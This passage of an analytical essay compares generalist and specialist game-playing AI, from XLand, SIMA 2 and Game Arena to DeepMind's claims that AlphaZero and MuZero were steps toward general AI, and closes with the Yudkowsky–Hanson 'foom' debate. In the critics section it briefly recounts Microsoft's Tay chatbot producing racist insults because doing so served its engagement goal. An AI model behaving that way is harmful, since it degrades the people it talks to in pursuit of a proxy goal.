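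Some newer systems use specialists in a similar way. *SEAgent* (2025) describes agents that learn to operate computer software. An agent that practised on all the applications from the beginning did worse than agents that each specialised in one. The researchers then trained a new network on the specialists' successful attempts and let it practise on every application. This generalist outperformed the specialists, so breadth does not always reduce skill, although, as with Newt, the specialists had to be trained first.

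### Practice on a vast range of tasks

DeepMind had already shown that an agent can become broadly competent without human recordings. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a 3D world whose software generates landscapes and games. Each player's goal combines simple relations, such as holding an object or being near one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. The agent receives its goal as part of its input and earns a point for every step at which it satisfies that goal.

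XLand had a common format from the start, with the same controls, first-person view and language for goals in every task. The main difficulty is choosing which tasks the agent should practise, because it learns little from tasks that are far too hard or too easy. The training program therefore keeps adjusting the tasks to the agent's current ability. Removing this adjustment cut the score on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65%.

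Early in training, the agent also earned reward for achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged it to experiment. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each later generation began by learning from the previous generation's best agent. When they left out the task adjustment and the reward for undoing goals, an agent starting from scratch learned nothing useful.

The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. It earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including capture the flag, which it had never practised. Earning some reward is a low standard, since it takes only one successful step in a two-minute episode. On a set of hand-designed tasks, the agent satisfied its goal for an average of 585 of 900 steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

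DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team described a successor, AdA, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA's version of XLand adds rules that the agent may not know in advance. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. AdA gets several attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, but its memory carries over between attempts. It can try combinations in the first attempt, find one that works and repeat it faster in the next.

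AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. It also improved at least as quickly as human players on most of a set of 30 new tasks designed by hand, although the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

AdA's speed at new tasks depends on its earlier training, which lasted 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at 7.5 observations a second. Its memory was also essential, since agents with a simpler kind of memory failed to adapt. Like MuZero, AdA learns to predict rewards, values and policies a few steps ahead, but it does not search before it acts.

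### Starting from a language model

XLand has coloured spheres and cubes but no menus, written signs or campfires. An agent that plays ordinary video games needs to recognise such things, and it can learn about many of them from text and images before it starts playing. This first stage of training on broad data is called pretraining.

DeepMind's SIMA Team took this route in *SIMA 2* (2025). They further trained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, on recordings of people playing 3D games, mixing in data like Gemini's original training data so that the model would keep its other abilities. They then trained the agent by trial and error on tasks where a program could check whether it had succeeded. The agent takes as input the same screen a human player sees, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements as text. The same format therefore works for any game that a person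 can play with a keyboard and mouse.

SIMA 2 trained in ten environments, including the commercial games *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. In these environments, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players under the same time limits, though it remained weak at combat.

Gemini Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini Pro could describe a game and reason about it, but they could hardly play it without the human recordings and later practice. On their own, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments, and Pro only 7.0%.

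Pretraining seems to have mattered more in unfamiliar games. In *Minecraft*, which neither agent had practised, SIMA 1 completed two of 50 kinds of task and SIMA 2 completed 26. SIMA 1 had learned language only from the descriptions attached to its training recordings, while SIMA 2 could draw on what Gemini had learned. SIMA 2 also had more game data and practised by trial and error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

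Learning the new skills weakened some of the old ones. Compared with the original Gemini model, SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower on a coding test, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor. They are much smaller than the complete loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen after training on actions alone, but they are still a clear case of interference.

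### Language models against trained experts

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, run Game Arena, where language models play against one another. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), Plomecka, Yan and colleagues analysed 147,015 matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The ten games include chess, poker, bargaining and a word game in which one copy of a model gives clues to another. Every model played at least eight games with the same weights, so today's language models cover a much more varied set of games than AlphaZero's three.

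The ratings use the Elo scale, and the overall rating counts each game equally. In each game, the weakest model is rated zero, so ratings in different columns can't be compared directly.

| | All ten games | Chess | Checkers | Dots and Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | 1,375 | 995 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | 1,076 | 908 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | 1,319 | 811 |
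| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 1,328 | 693 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 693 | 1,162 | 678 |
| o3 | 165 | 931 | 987 | 292 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads overall and in all three of these games. It uses about 16,000 tokens per chess move, which costs 16 cents. Other models are more uneven. Claude Opus 5 ranks sixth at both checkers and Dots and Boxes but only 26th at chess, where o3, an older model, would be expected to score about 80% against it.

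Game Arena measures breadth better than playing strength, because all the players are language models. A model could rank first in every game and still lose badly to a program built for just one of them. Two of the ten games, checkers and Four in a Row, are solved, so a perfect opponent exists for each.

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared language models with trained experts. They had OpenAI's o1 model invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code to run them. After they removed games that crashed, went on too long or failed other checks, 126 remained. In one, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, while a composite number also gives points to the opponent.

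Each game had its own expert agent, with a separate network trained through self-play for only a million steps. The agent simulated 100 continuations before each move. The language models received the rules, the position and a list of legal moves, and played 30 games against each expert. Models that answered directly, such as GPT-4o, won between 7% and 10% of their games. Models that reasoned at length before answering won between 31% and 36%, and o1 won the most.

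Even these experts were not the strongest available. Verma and colleagues saved each network at four stages of training, found a pair of versions in which one clearly beat the other, and used the loser as the language models' opponent. The stronger versions won 91% of their games against these opponents and o1 won 36%, a difference of about 500 Elo points. This figure is rough because it averages over very different games, and picking the most lopsided pairs probably exaggerates the stronger versions' lead.

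Language models have also improved a great deal since then. Gemini 4 Carbon's overall rating in Game Arena is 260 points above o3's, so it would be expected to score 82% against o3, which is newer than o1. The 36% result is therefore a poor guide to how current models would do on the generated games.

In a more recent test, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each language model had one hour to write a program that plays *StarCraft: Brood War*, a fast strategy game. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against the three strongest programs written by people, a gap of about 450 Elo points. McPheeters attributes part of this gap to the one-hour limit. The language model builds a specialist instead of playing the game itself, much as an agent might handle a new game by running AlphaZero's algorithm on it.

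In both comparisons, the generalist's side would win fewer than one game in ten against the specialists. The StarCraft figure is the better guide to the present, but it measures programming under time pressure as well as knowledge of the game. Neither test includes AlphaZero's games. Game Arena includes chess but no chess engines, so its ratings don't show how Gemini 4 Carbon would do against Stockfish or AlphaZero.

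### New tasks and broad training data

Verma and colleagues raise a common objection to claims that such systems are general. A language model may do well at many tasks only because its training data covered them, and that data may now include tasks that once tested generalisation. Chollet makes a similar complaint about skill gained from unlimited data.

The objection is right that the breadth comes from the training tasks. The Adaptive Agents Team tested this directly by training agents on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Agents of the same size did better on tasks from neither pool after training on the larger one, and the larger of two networks gained more from it. But this improvement on new tasks also counts against the word "only" in the objection.

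How an agent acquired its skills matters mainly when it faces new tasks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the current aim as a single policy that does well across many environments, including unseen ones, by reusing knowledge of objects and physics. The evidence on how well existing agents do this is mixed.

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of Gato's training and then fine-tuned smaller versions of it, training them a little further on a few demonstrations of each task. Earlier training on all the other data helped most with balancing a pole and assembling parts using a robot arm. In a navigation task, data from similar tasks helped as much as the full collection. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with random starting parameters seemed to do better than any pretrained one. Reed and colleagues suspect this is because Boxing looks too different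 from the rest of the data.

The benefit was much larger when the new task was close to an old one. Gato had already learned to stack red blocks on blue ones when Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of a real robot stacking blue on green, along with some simulated examples. It then succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

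Lee and colleagues held back five Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each on a million steps of recorded play. They also trained one of the methods they tested, CQL, from scratch on the same recordings, and it did worse than when it had first been trained on the other 41 games. These tests show transfer, but a copy fine-tuned for one game is a new specialist unless it can still play the others.

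Performance on a new task without further training is stronger evidence of breadth. The generated games test this well because they did not exist when the language models were trained. They also differ considerably from one another. A plagiarism detector matched each game's code with the most similar code from another game and found a median similarity score of 0.41, compared with 0.72 for known plagiarism. The games still consist of familiar parts, such as prime numbers and rock-paper-scissors, so the models had to combine old knowledge in new ways. The models won about a third of the games against a trained opponent, which shows that they often could do this. Inventing the games might have given o1 an advantage, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was within the margin of error.

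*Minecraft* is a weaker test of SIMA 2 because there is so much writing and so many pictures about it online. The SIMA Team therefore also used *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that first appeared in 2024. SIMA 2's success rate there was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's. People who had played other video games but not *ASKA* completed about 32% of a sample of the tasks on their first attempt. The team says SIMA 2 is approaching the level of these newcomers, but warns against a direct comparison because people and agents failed in different ways. The newcomers also had broad experience to draw on, including years of playing other games and a lifetime of handling real objects.

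Agents tend to fail when a new task requires something that was rare in training. In one of AdA's hand-designed tests, the player must use one object as a tool to move another. People could do it, but AdA couldn't, and the situation hardly ever occurs in XLand. More attempts do not help if an agent's training never taught it to try the right kind of action.

An agent can also keep training in a new game. The SIMA Team had SIMA 2 practise a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA*, while a Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 learned from these scored attempts, without human demonstrations of the game. After several rounds, it passed the success mark of 50 across the whole set, and on some tasks it scored higher than the reference recordings of human play.

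## DeepMind's claim that these programs were steps toward general AI

Gato and SIMA 2 can do many kinds of task because they were trained on many, and neither searches a tree of possible actions before acting. DeepMind trained AlphaZero and MuZero on one game at a time, but has described them since 2018 as steps toward general AI. That description combines several claims about the algorithm, the trained systems and their usefulness outside games, and some are much better supported than others.

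### From "algorithm" to "system"

Silver and colleagues published the AlphaZero preprint in December 2017 and announced the full results a year later. VentureBeat (2018) reported that Silver and Hassabis also presented the results to journalists at a conference in Montreal. DeepMind announced MuZero in December 2020. Google DeepMind's website now covers both programs on one page, *AlphaZero and MuZero*.

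| | Words used | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues, 2017 preprint | "a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm" | The training algorithm |
| Silver and colleagues, 2018 announcement | "a single system that taught itself from scratch" | Three agents, as if they were one |
| Hassabis, in VentureBeat | "a stepping stone for us all the way to general AI" | A research programme |
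| Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2020 announcement | "a significant step forward in the pursuit of general-purpose algorithms" | The training algorithm |
| Google DeepMind, current page | "powerful, general AI systems" | The systems themselves |

In the preprint, Silver and colleagues made a claim about an algorithm, not about general AI, and the match results support it. They exaggerated only the algorithm's range, writing of "many challenging domains" after testing it on three board games.

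The 2018 announcement is less consistent. It introduces AlphaZero as a single system but later refers to "the fully trained systems" that played the matches. The plural is correct because a different network played each game. Silver was more exact when he spoke to reporters in Montreal about building "a general-purpose learning system" that could teach itself many games. AlphaZero's algorithm fits that description, at least for board games.

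On the current page, "general" describes the systems, and the step called "important" in 2018 is now called "crucial". Taken literally, the phrase "general AI systems" is wrong, because every AlphaZero and MuZero agent in DeepMind's results plays only one game. The phrase is defensible only if "system" means the training algorithm, and readers who didn't already know that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game would have no reason to read it that way.

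The press sometimes blurred the difference between a general algorithm and a general player too. Fortune (2020) reported that the MuZero algorithm had learned to play chess, Go, shogi and many Atari games. This suggests one player with all these skills, but the algorithm trained a separate player for each game.

At least one person who followed AI research had always thought of MuZero as one system. In an online forum discussion of DeepMind's XLand agents, someone asked whether the same technique could train one agent to play both chess and Go, and this person replied that MuZero had already done so. When challenged, they checked the *Nature* paper, found that it described an architecture for learning different games, and admitted their mistake. Someone else then confirmed that the agents were different. This single exchange doesn't show how common the mistake was.

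### The argument of 2018

Silver and colleagues gave their reasons near the end of the 2018 announcement. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To solve a wide range of real-world problems, intelligent systems must be flexible and generalise to new situations.
2. Existing systems can master a specific skill, but they often fail when the task changes even slightly.
3. AlphaZero mastered three complex games, and could potentially master any game of perfect information.
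4. AlphaZero is therefore an important step toward overcoming the failure described in step 2.

Step 2 describes a fault in trained agents. For example, a program that has learned Go on the full board might play badly on a smaller one. Step 3 describes a merit of the training algorithm. DeepMind gave the algorithm a new network and millions of new practice games whenever the game changed, so the results don't show a trained agent coping with a changed task.

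The argument fails on either meaning of "AlphaZero". If the name refers to the chess agent, step 3 is false, because that agent mastered only chess. If it refers to the algorithm, step 3 is true of the three games but irrelevant to whether trained agents break when a task changes. AlphaZero's agents are good examples of this fault, since the chess agent can't play shogi, a related game.

The extension to "potentially any perfect information game" was a conjecture. Backgammon is such a game under the usual definition, since both players see the whole board, but AlphaZero's search had no way to handle dice.

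A fair test of step 2 would be to change one rule of chess and measure how well an agent trained on ordinary chess plays under the new rule, before and after a little more practice. DeepMind could have run such a test in 2020, when its researchers used AlphaZero to study how rule changes affect chess. They trained it from scratch for each of nine variants, including one without castling. This suited their purpose, but did not show how much such an agent would have had to relearn.

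The argument works best as a claim about human labour, and on that reading its conclusion is true. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues complained that strong chess programs "cannot be generalised to other problems without significant human effort". If "failing at modified tasks" means that engineers must rebuild a program for each new game, AlphaZero went a long way toward solving the problem for board games. People still had to supply the rules and the format of the board, but they no longer had to write strategy by hand. The 2018 wording gives little support to this reading, though, because it concerns systems that fail when given a new task.

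One can also defend the word "step" by citing the research's purpose. Murray Campbell, who helped to build Deep Blue, told Popular Science (*When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance*, 2018) that researchers tackle games because games are a constrained environment in which the field can make progress. On this view, AlphaZero didn't need to be a general agent, or even resemble one, as long as its techniques later helped to build one, which nobody could have known in 2018.

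DeepMind was also working on broad agents at the time. In February 2018 it released IMPALA, which learned 57 Atari games and 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), practice at one task seemed to help IMPALA with others. Step 3 requires this kind of evidence, but here it came from IMPALA rather than from AlphaZero or MuZero.

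### What critics said at the time

Julian Togelius, who works on game-playing AI at New York University, called AlphaZero "a clever algorithm" and "very good work". He also observed that it needed 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (NYU Tandon School of Engineering, *DeepMind's Go playing software can now beat you at two more games*).

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that the algorithm was so general. "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily," he told Quanta Magazine, because games are unusual problems. A game has an exact goal. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly while obeying the law and giving proper weight to human life, and nobody knows how to express that as a number. A badly chosen goal can also produce bad behaviour. Domingos gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to engage people, which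 produced racist insults because they did this very well.

Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robot arms, added that all the famous results came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly. She said simulated physics could teach a robot arm the basics, but not the details of touch it needs to screw on a bottle cap.

MuZero addressed part of this a year later by planning with a model it had learned. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had warned in the same article of a huge difference between a perfect model and a learned estimate of a complex reality. MuZero's learned model was as useful as the real rules in Go but seemed less accurate in Atari, which fits Bengio's warning. MuZero also needed years of practice for each Atari game, which only a simulator can supply because a robot arm would wear out first. So MuZero could plan without a simulator, but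 it still needed one for training, as well as a score to maximise.

The most detailed criticism came from a psychologist. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected mainly to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had started as a blank slate. He wrote cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing the world, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and network layers that recognise the same pattern anywhere on it. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had no built-in tree search, rules or board layout, and was much closer to a blank slate.

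He concluded that AlphaGo Zero's success showed the value of building in the right structure. His argument was partly guesswork, because he assumed that the earlier Atari program would have failed at Go and suspected, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried this and not reported it. DeepMind's own measurements are stronger support for his conclusion, since AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with the built-in search than without it.

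Marcus also listed things a human Go player can do that the program could not: say whether the position is symmetrical, choose moves that deliberately lose territory, or switch to a board of another size or shape without starting again. These are slightly modified tasks in the sense of the 2018 announcement, which appeared eleven months later. He added that there was no evidence the program could transfer what it had learned from one game to another.

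He thought success at Go, chess and shogi suggested that the same methods might suffice for other two-player games with no chance, no hidden information and a fixed list of moves, but that there was less reason to expect success the further a task was from these games. His view has held up well, since poker and backgammon both required new kinds of search, as he had expected for tasks with hidden information or chance.

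Marcus's more specific prediction was less accurate. He thought that a program for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs. MuZero handled both with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero, because its search didn't use the rules. But it kept the tree search, added machinery for learning a model, and used different settings for the two kinds of game. Marcus had also written that people had to program the rules into the system because it couldn't learn them. MuZero made that criticism out of date, but his point about transfer applies to MuZero as much as to AlphaZero.

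Other outsiders accepted DeepMind's description with a qualification. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) calls the results "remarkable steps towards General AI" but says AlphaZero is still a long way from it. In a comparison with Deep Blue, it lists AlphaZero as "potentially generalizable". The word "potentially" matters because the chess agent itself was no more able to play another game than Deep Blue was.

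### Superhuman and narrow

DeepMind researchers have since published a scale that rates AlphaZero as narrow rather than general. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out this framework, "Levels of AGI", in *Position*. The group included Shane Legg, who had helped to define machine intelligence as an average over environments. The framework rates performance and generality separately. Performance runs from Level 1, equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, to Level 5, better than everyone. Generality is either "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

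| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5, Superhuman | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |
| Level 4, Exceptional | AlphaGo, Deep Blue | None yet |
| Level 1, Emerging | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |

These placements date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues call them approximate. Language models have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't affect AlphaZero's placement. DeepMind's own researchers class it as narrow, although the company's website calls it a general AI system.

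Even a single agent that played chess, shogi and Go would probably be rated narrow, because three board games are a clearly scoped set of tasks. The framework also doesn't capture what was new about AlphaZero, because it rates finished systems by what they can do. It puts AlphaZero in the same category as Stockfish, although people built Stockfish for chess, while AlphaZero's algorithm also produced experts at shogi and Go.

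Morris and colleagues' framework treats the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality. AlphaZero's algorithm can learn a new board game, but its trained chess network can't, so AlphaZero meets even this part of the definition only if the algorithm counts as part of the system.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the two-way split between narrow and general and prefer five levels of breadth. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades agents by how many tasks they master and how varied those tasks are. A finer scale could distinguish an agent that plays three games from one that plays only chess, but it wouldn't raise the rating of AlphaZero's three agents, because each plays only one game.

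DeepMind's later work on general AI uses the game results in the same limited way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Go and shogi to support the claim that AI can surpass people at particular tasks, and treats the trend toward more flexible systems as a separate point. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which follows on from the "Levels" framework, proposes comparing systems with people across the main aspects of human cognition. Even a very strong chess program would do badly on such a test if it could only play chess.

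### Turning other problems into games

In 2020, Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that MuZero's ideas would help with robotics, industrial systems and other "messy real-world environments". DeepMind repeats this hope on its current page, citing as evidence faster methods for matrix multiplication, sorting and hashing, and better video compression. It also used AlphaZero's algorithm to prove theorems. These projects are the best test of whether the algorithm generalizes beyond games, though each involved much new design.

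Matrix multiplication combines two tables of numbers into a third, and computers do an enormous amount of it. The school method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Treating each 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method.

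Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a game for one player. Their program is called AlphaTensor. The position is a three-dimensional array that records which products go into which entries of the answer. For 2 × 2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, eight of which contain a 1 and the rest a 0. At each move *t*, the player chooses three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*, and subtracts their product from the array:

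S_t = S_(t−1) − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The symbol ⊗ means that the cell at position (i, j, k) falls by u_i × v_j × w_k. The game ends when every cell is zero. Each move subtracts one point from the score and corresponds to one multiplication in the finished method. The school method clears one cell at a time and scores −8, while Strassen's scores −7.

AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's central idea of a network that guides a tree search and learns from the finished games. It also used Sampled AlphaZero, an extension that searches only a sample of the possible moves, because most of these problems allow more than a trillion moves at each step. Much of the rest was new. Fawzi and colleagues designed a transformer for three-dimensional arrays and trained it on five million examples with known solutions, which they made by picking lists of numbers at random and computing the array those lists produce. AlphaZero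 had become more general by no longer using the symmetries of Go, but AlphaTensor used the symmetries of its own problem by playing from many equivalent versions of each starting array.

One AlphaTensor agent worked on all matrix sizes up to 5 × 5. The program padded small arrays with zeros and picked a size at random for each game. Fawzi and colleagues found that training on all sizes together gave better results, because what the agent learned from one size helped with others. AlphaTensor therefore had the single-agent generality and transfer that AlphaZero lacked, but only within a family of very similar tasks.

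AlphaTensor's best-known result was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one from 80 to 76. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a broader system in which Gemini language models write and revise programs, found a method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of real or complex numbers. AlphaTensor had not beaten 49 for these matrices.

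AlphaDev searched for faster ways to sort short lists. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) describes this search as another single-player game, in which each move adds one instruction to a program in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. After each move, AlphaDev runs the unfinished program on test lists and receives a reward for sorting them correctly and quickly. For lists of three numbers, it can test every possible order.

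For AlphaDev, DeepMind again kept the learning method and redesigned the network's input. The network has to represent both the program so far and its effects on the processor's memory and registers, as He (2023) explains in a news report. The reward includes the program's actual running time, whereas some earlier methods used indirect estimates of speed (*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). The resulting sorting code was up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. It is now part of a standard library for the programming language C++.

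DeepMind then applied AlphaDev to hashing, which turns data such as a name into a short code that a computer can look up quickly. For inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, it found a method that was 30% faster. Mankowitz and Michi describe this as evidence of AlphaDev's "ability to generalise". It is evidence that the algorithm generalises, but they report no test of whether a network trained on sorting could do hashing, or learn it faster than an untrained one.

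The current page credits these programs with sorting, hashing and matrix multiplication methods "used trillions of times a day". Mankowitz and Michi give similar figures for sorting and hashing. Fawzi and colleagues make a much weaker claim for AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication methods, reporting speed tests on two kinds of chip.

DeepMind also applied MuZero to a task closer to everyday use, compressing video for YouTube. An encoder has to set how much detail to keep in each frame, and data used for one frame is not available for later ones. DeepMind trained MuZero to choose these settings. The planning method carried over, but video compression has no winner, so the researchers counted an attempt as a win if it beat the agent's own recent results on the same video. DeepMind reported in 2022 that this reduced the amount of data by about 4% on average. One agent could compress many different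 videos, but it made the same kind of choice in all of them.

AlphaProof is the most interesting case because it combines AlphaZero's algorithm with a broadly trained network. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof starts from a pretrained language model instead of random parameters. It searches for proofs, and each verified proof becomes training data. Since few people write mathematics in Lean, DeepMind had a Gemini model translate about a million problems into it. AlphaProof then spent weeks proving or disproving millions of statements.

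At the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs took up to three days on some problems.

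AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It made up variations of a problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), in an online discussion among Lean users, relays examples from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. AlphaProof might try a statement for even numbers only, for fractions, or for numbers below some limit. To show that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*, for instance, it could begin with even *n*. That proof might contain a step that also works for odd *n*, and training on the proof makes the network more likely to try that step again.

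Before the contest, one AlphaProof agent could already prove statements in several branches of mathematics, so it was much broader than a chess network. But it needed further training to solve the hardest problems. If those three days of training count as part of solving the problem, a single agent solved it, but if an agent has to answer with the parameters it started with, AlphaProof was partly building a specialist for each hard problem. In 2025 a version of Gemini surpassed DeepMind's earlier Olympiad result, reaching the gold-medal standard while working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

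These projects show that AlphaZero's algorithm is useful well outside board games, but they don't fulfil the hope about messy environments. A computer can check exactly whether a list is in order, whether a proof is valid and how large a compressed video is, and it can repeat the attempt as many times as needed. Domingos and Finn had said that AlphaZero's methods need a clear goal and a perfect simulation, and all of these problems offer both. The critics may have underestimated how many valuable problems meet those requirements.

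Quanta Magazine reported in 2018 that DeepMind's team had suggested its techniques might soon help with protein folding, and speculated that a machine could treat folding as a game. AlphaFold did solve much of the problem, but with a different method, learning from protein structures that scientists had already worked out instead of from self-play.

### Where the programs' creators now stand

Silver now describes the limits of programs of AlphaZero's generation much as Domingos did. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay, he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote that such programs never progressed from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended problems in the real world. They credit human data with giving language models a much wider range of abilities, but they think that when the field turned to that data, it lost the ability of a program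 like AlphaZero to discover knowledge that people don't have. They want future agents to learn mostly from their own experience again, this time in the real world and over long periods. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience.

Hassabis puts more weight on adding planning in the style of AlphaGo and AlphaZero to general models, which he has described as a likely route to general AI. The general model would supply knowledge of the world, and planning would let the system find solutions better than those in its training data.

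Both men treat AlphaZero as a source of methods for a general agent rather than as an early version of one. In that sense it is fair to call AlphaZero a step toward general AI. AlphaProof is good evidence for this, because AlphaZero's algorithm made a broadly trained network much better at mathematics. Google DeepMind's description of the step as "crucial" is harder to justify, because Gato and SIMA 2 became competent at many tasks without AlphaZero's search. To show that the step was crucial, DeepMind would need a general agent that relies on AlphaZero's methods and does much worse without them. AlphaProof relies on them, but it isn't a general agent because it can only prove theorems.

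## What the two kinds of generality imply for forecasts of general AI

People have also used AlphaZero and its relatives to predict how soon general AI will arrive. In its simplest form, the prediction rests on three premises:

1. One simple method has mastered several domains.
2. Those domains are representative of the tasks a general AI would have to do.
3. A method that succeeds at one task after another leads to one agent that can do them all.

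If all three premises hold, general AI needs little more than this method and some time. But DeepMind's results are evidence mainly about the first premise. The third infers that a single agent can do every task from the fact that each task has some agent that can do it. Separately trained experts, however many there are, cannot justify that inference.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017) gave a more careful argument in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published days after the AlphaGo Zero paper and six weeks before the AlphaZero paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, had argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many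 companies, while Yudkowsky thought that architecture, a system's basic design, mattered far more.

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program had become stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had built it with a simple design, without relying on a market of suppliers. Computer Go had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing any human in about two years, even without a program that improved its own design.

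Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI" and that people obviously do something that makes them much more general. But he argued that if progress were going to be slow and domain-specific even for systems with human-like generality, progress should not have been so fast and simple for a system without that generality.

This argument assumes that progress on a narrow system is a fair guide to progress on a broad one, though it doesn't assume that separate successes lead to one broad agent. AlphaGo Zero may have improved quickly because its task was narrow, with an exact goal and unlimited practice.

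Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at specific tasks in many fields, such as linear regression, which fits a formula to data, and methods for sorting lists. None had brought human-level AI close, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. In his experience, most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. He thought progress, averaged over all domains, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

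Linear regression also has algorithmic generality. The same procedure can predict house prices or rainfall, but it has to be fitted separately to each, and a formula fitted to house prices can't predict rainfall. If algorithmic generality is this old and common, one more case of it is weak evidence that general AI is near. But the comparison understates what AlphaGo Zero achieved, because regression needs someone to supply the data and AlphaGo Zero generated its own.

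A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that it wasn't clear what to count as the AI system. The network by itself plays one game, while the whole setup of search and self-play learns to play games. The reader thought the result suggested a tool that could learn many tasks, but only one at a time. The reader also wondered whether a future AI might do the tinkering that DeepMind's researchers had done, and train narrow parts for itself.

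Hanson said that the best evidence on whether broad systems must be complex would come from broad systems themselves. Some now exist, and they partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, commented in 2020 under Yudkowsky's post that much of it applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised algorithms and kept improving as it grew, which favours Yudkowsky's view of architecture.

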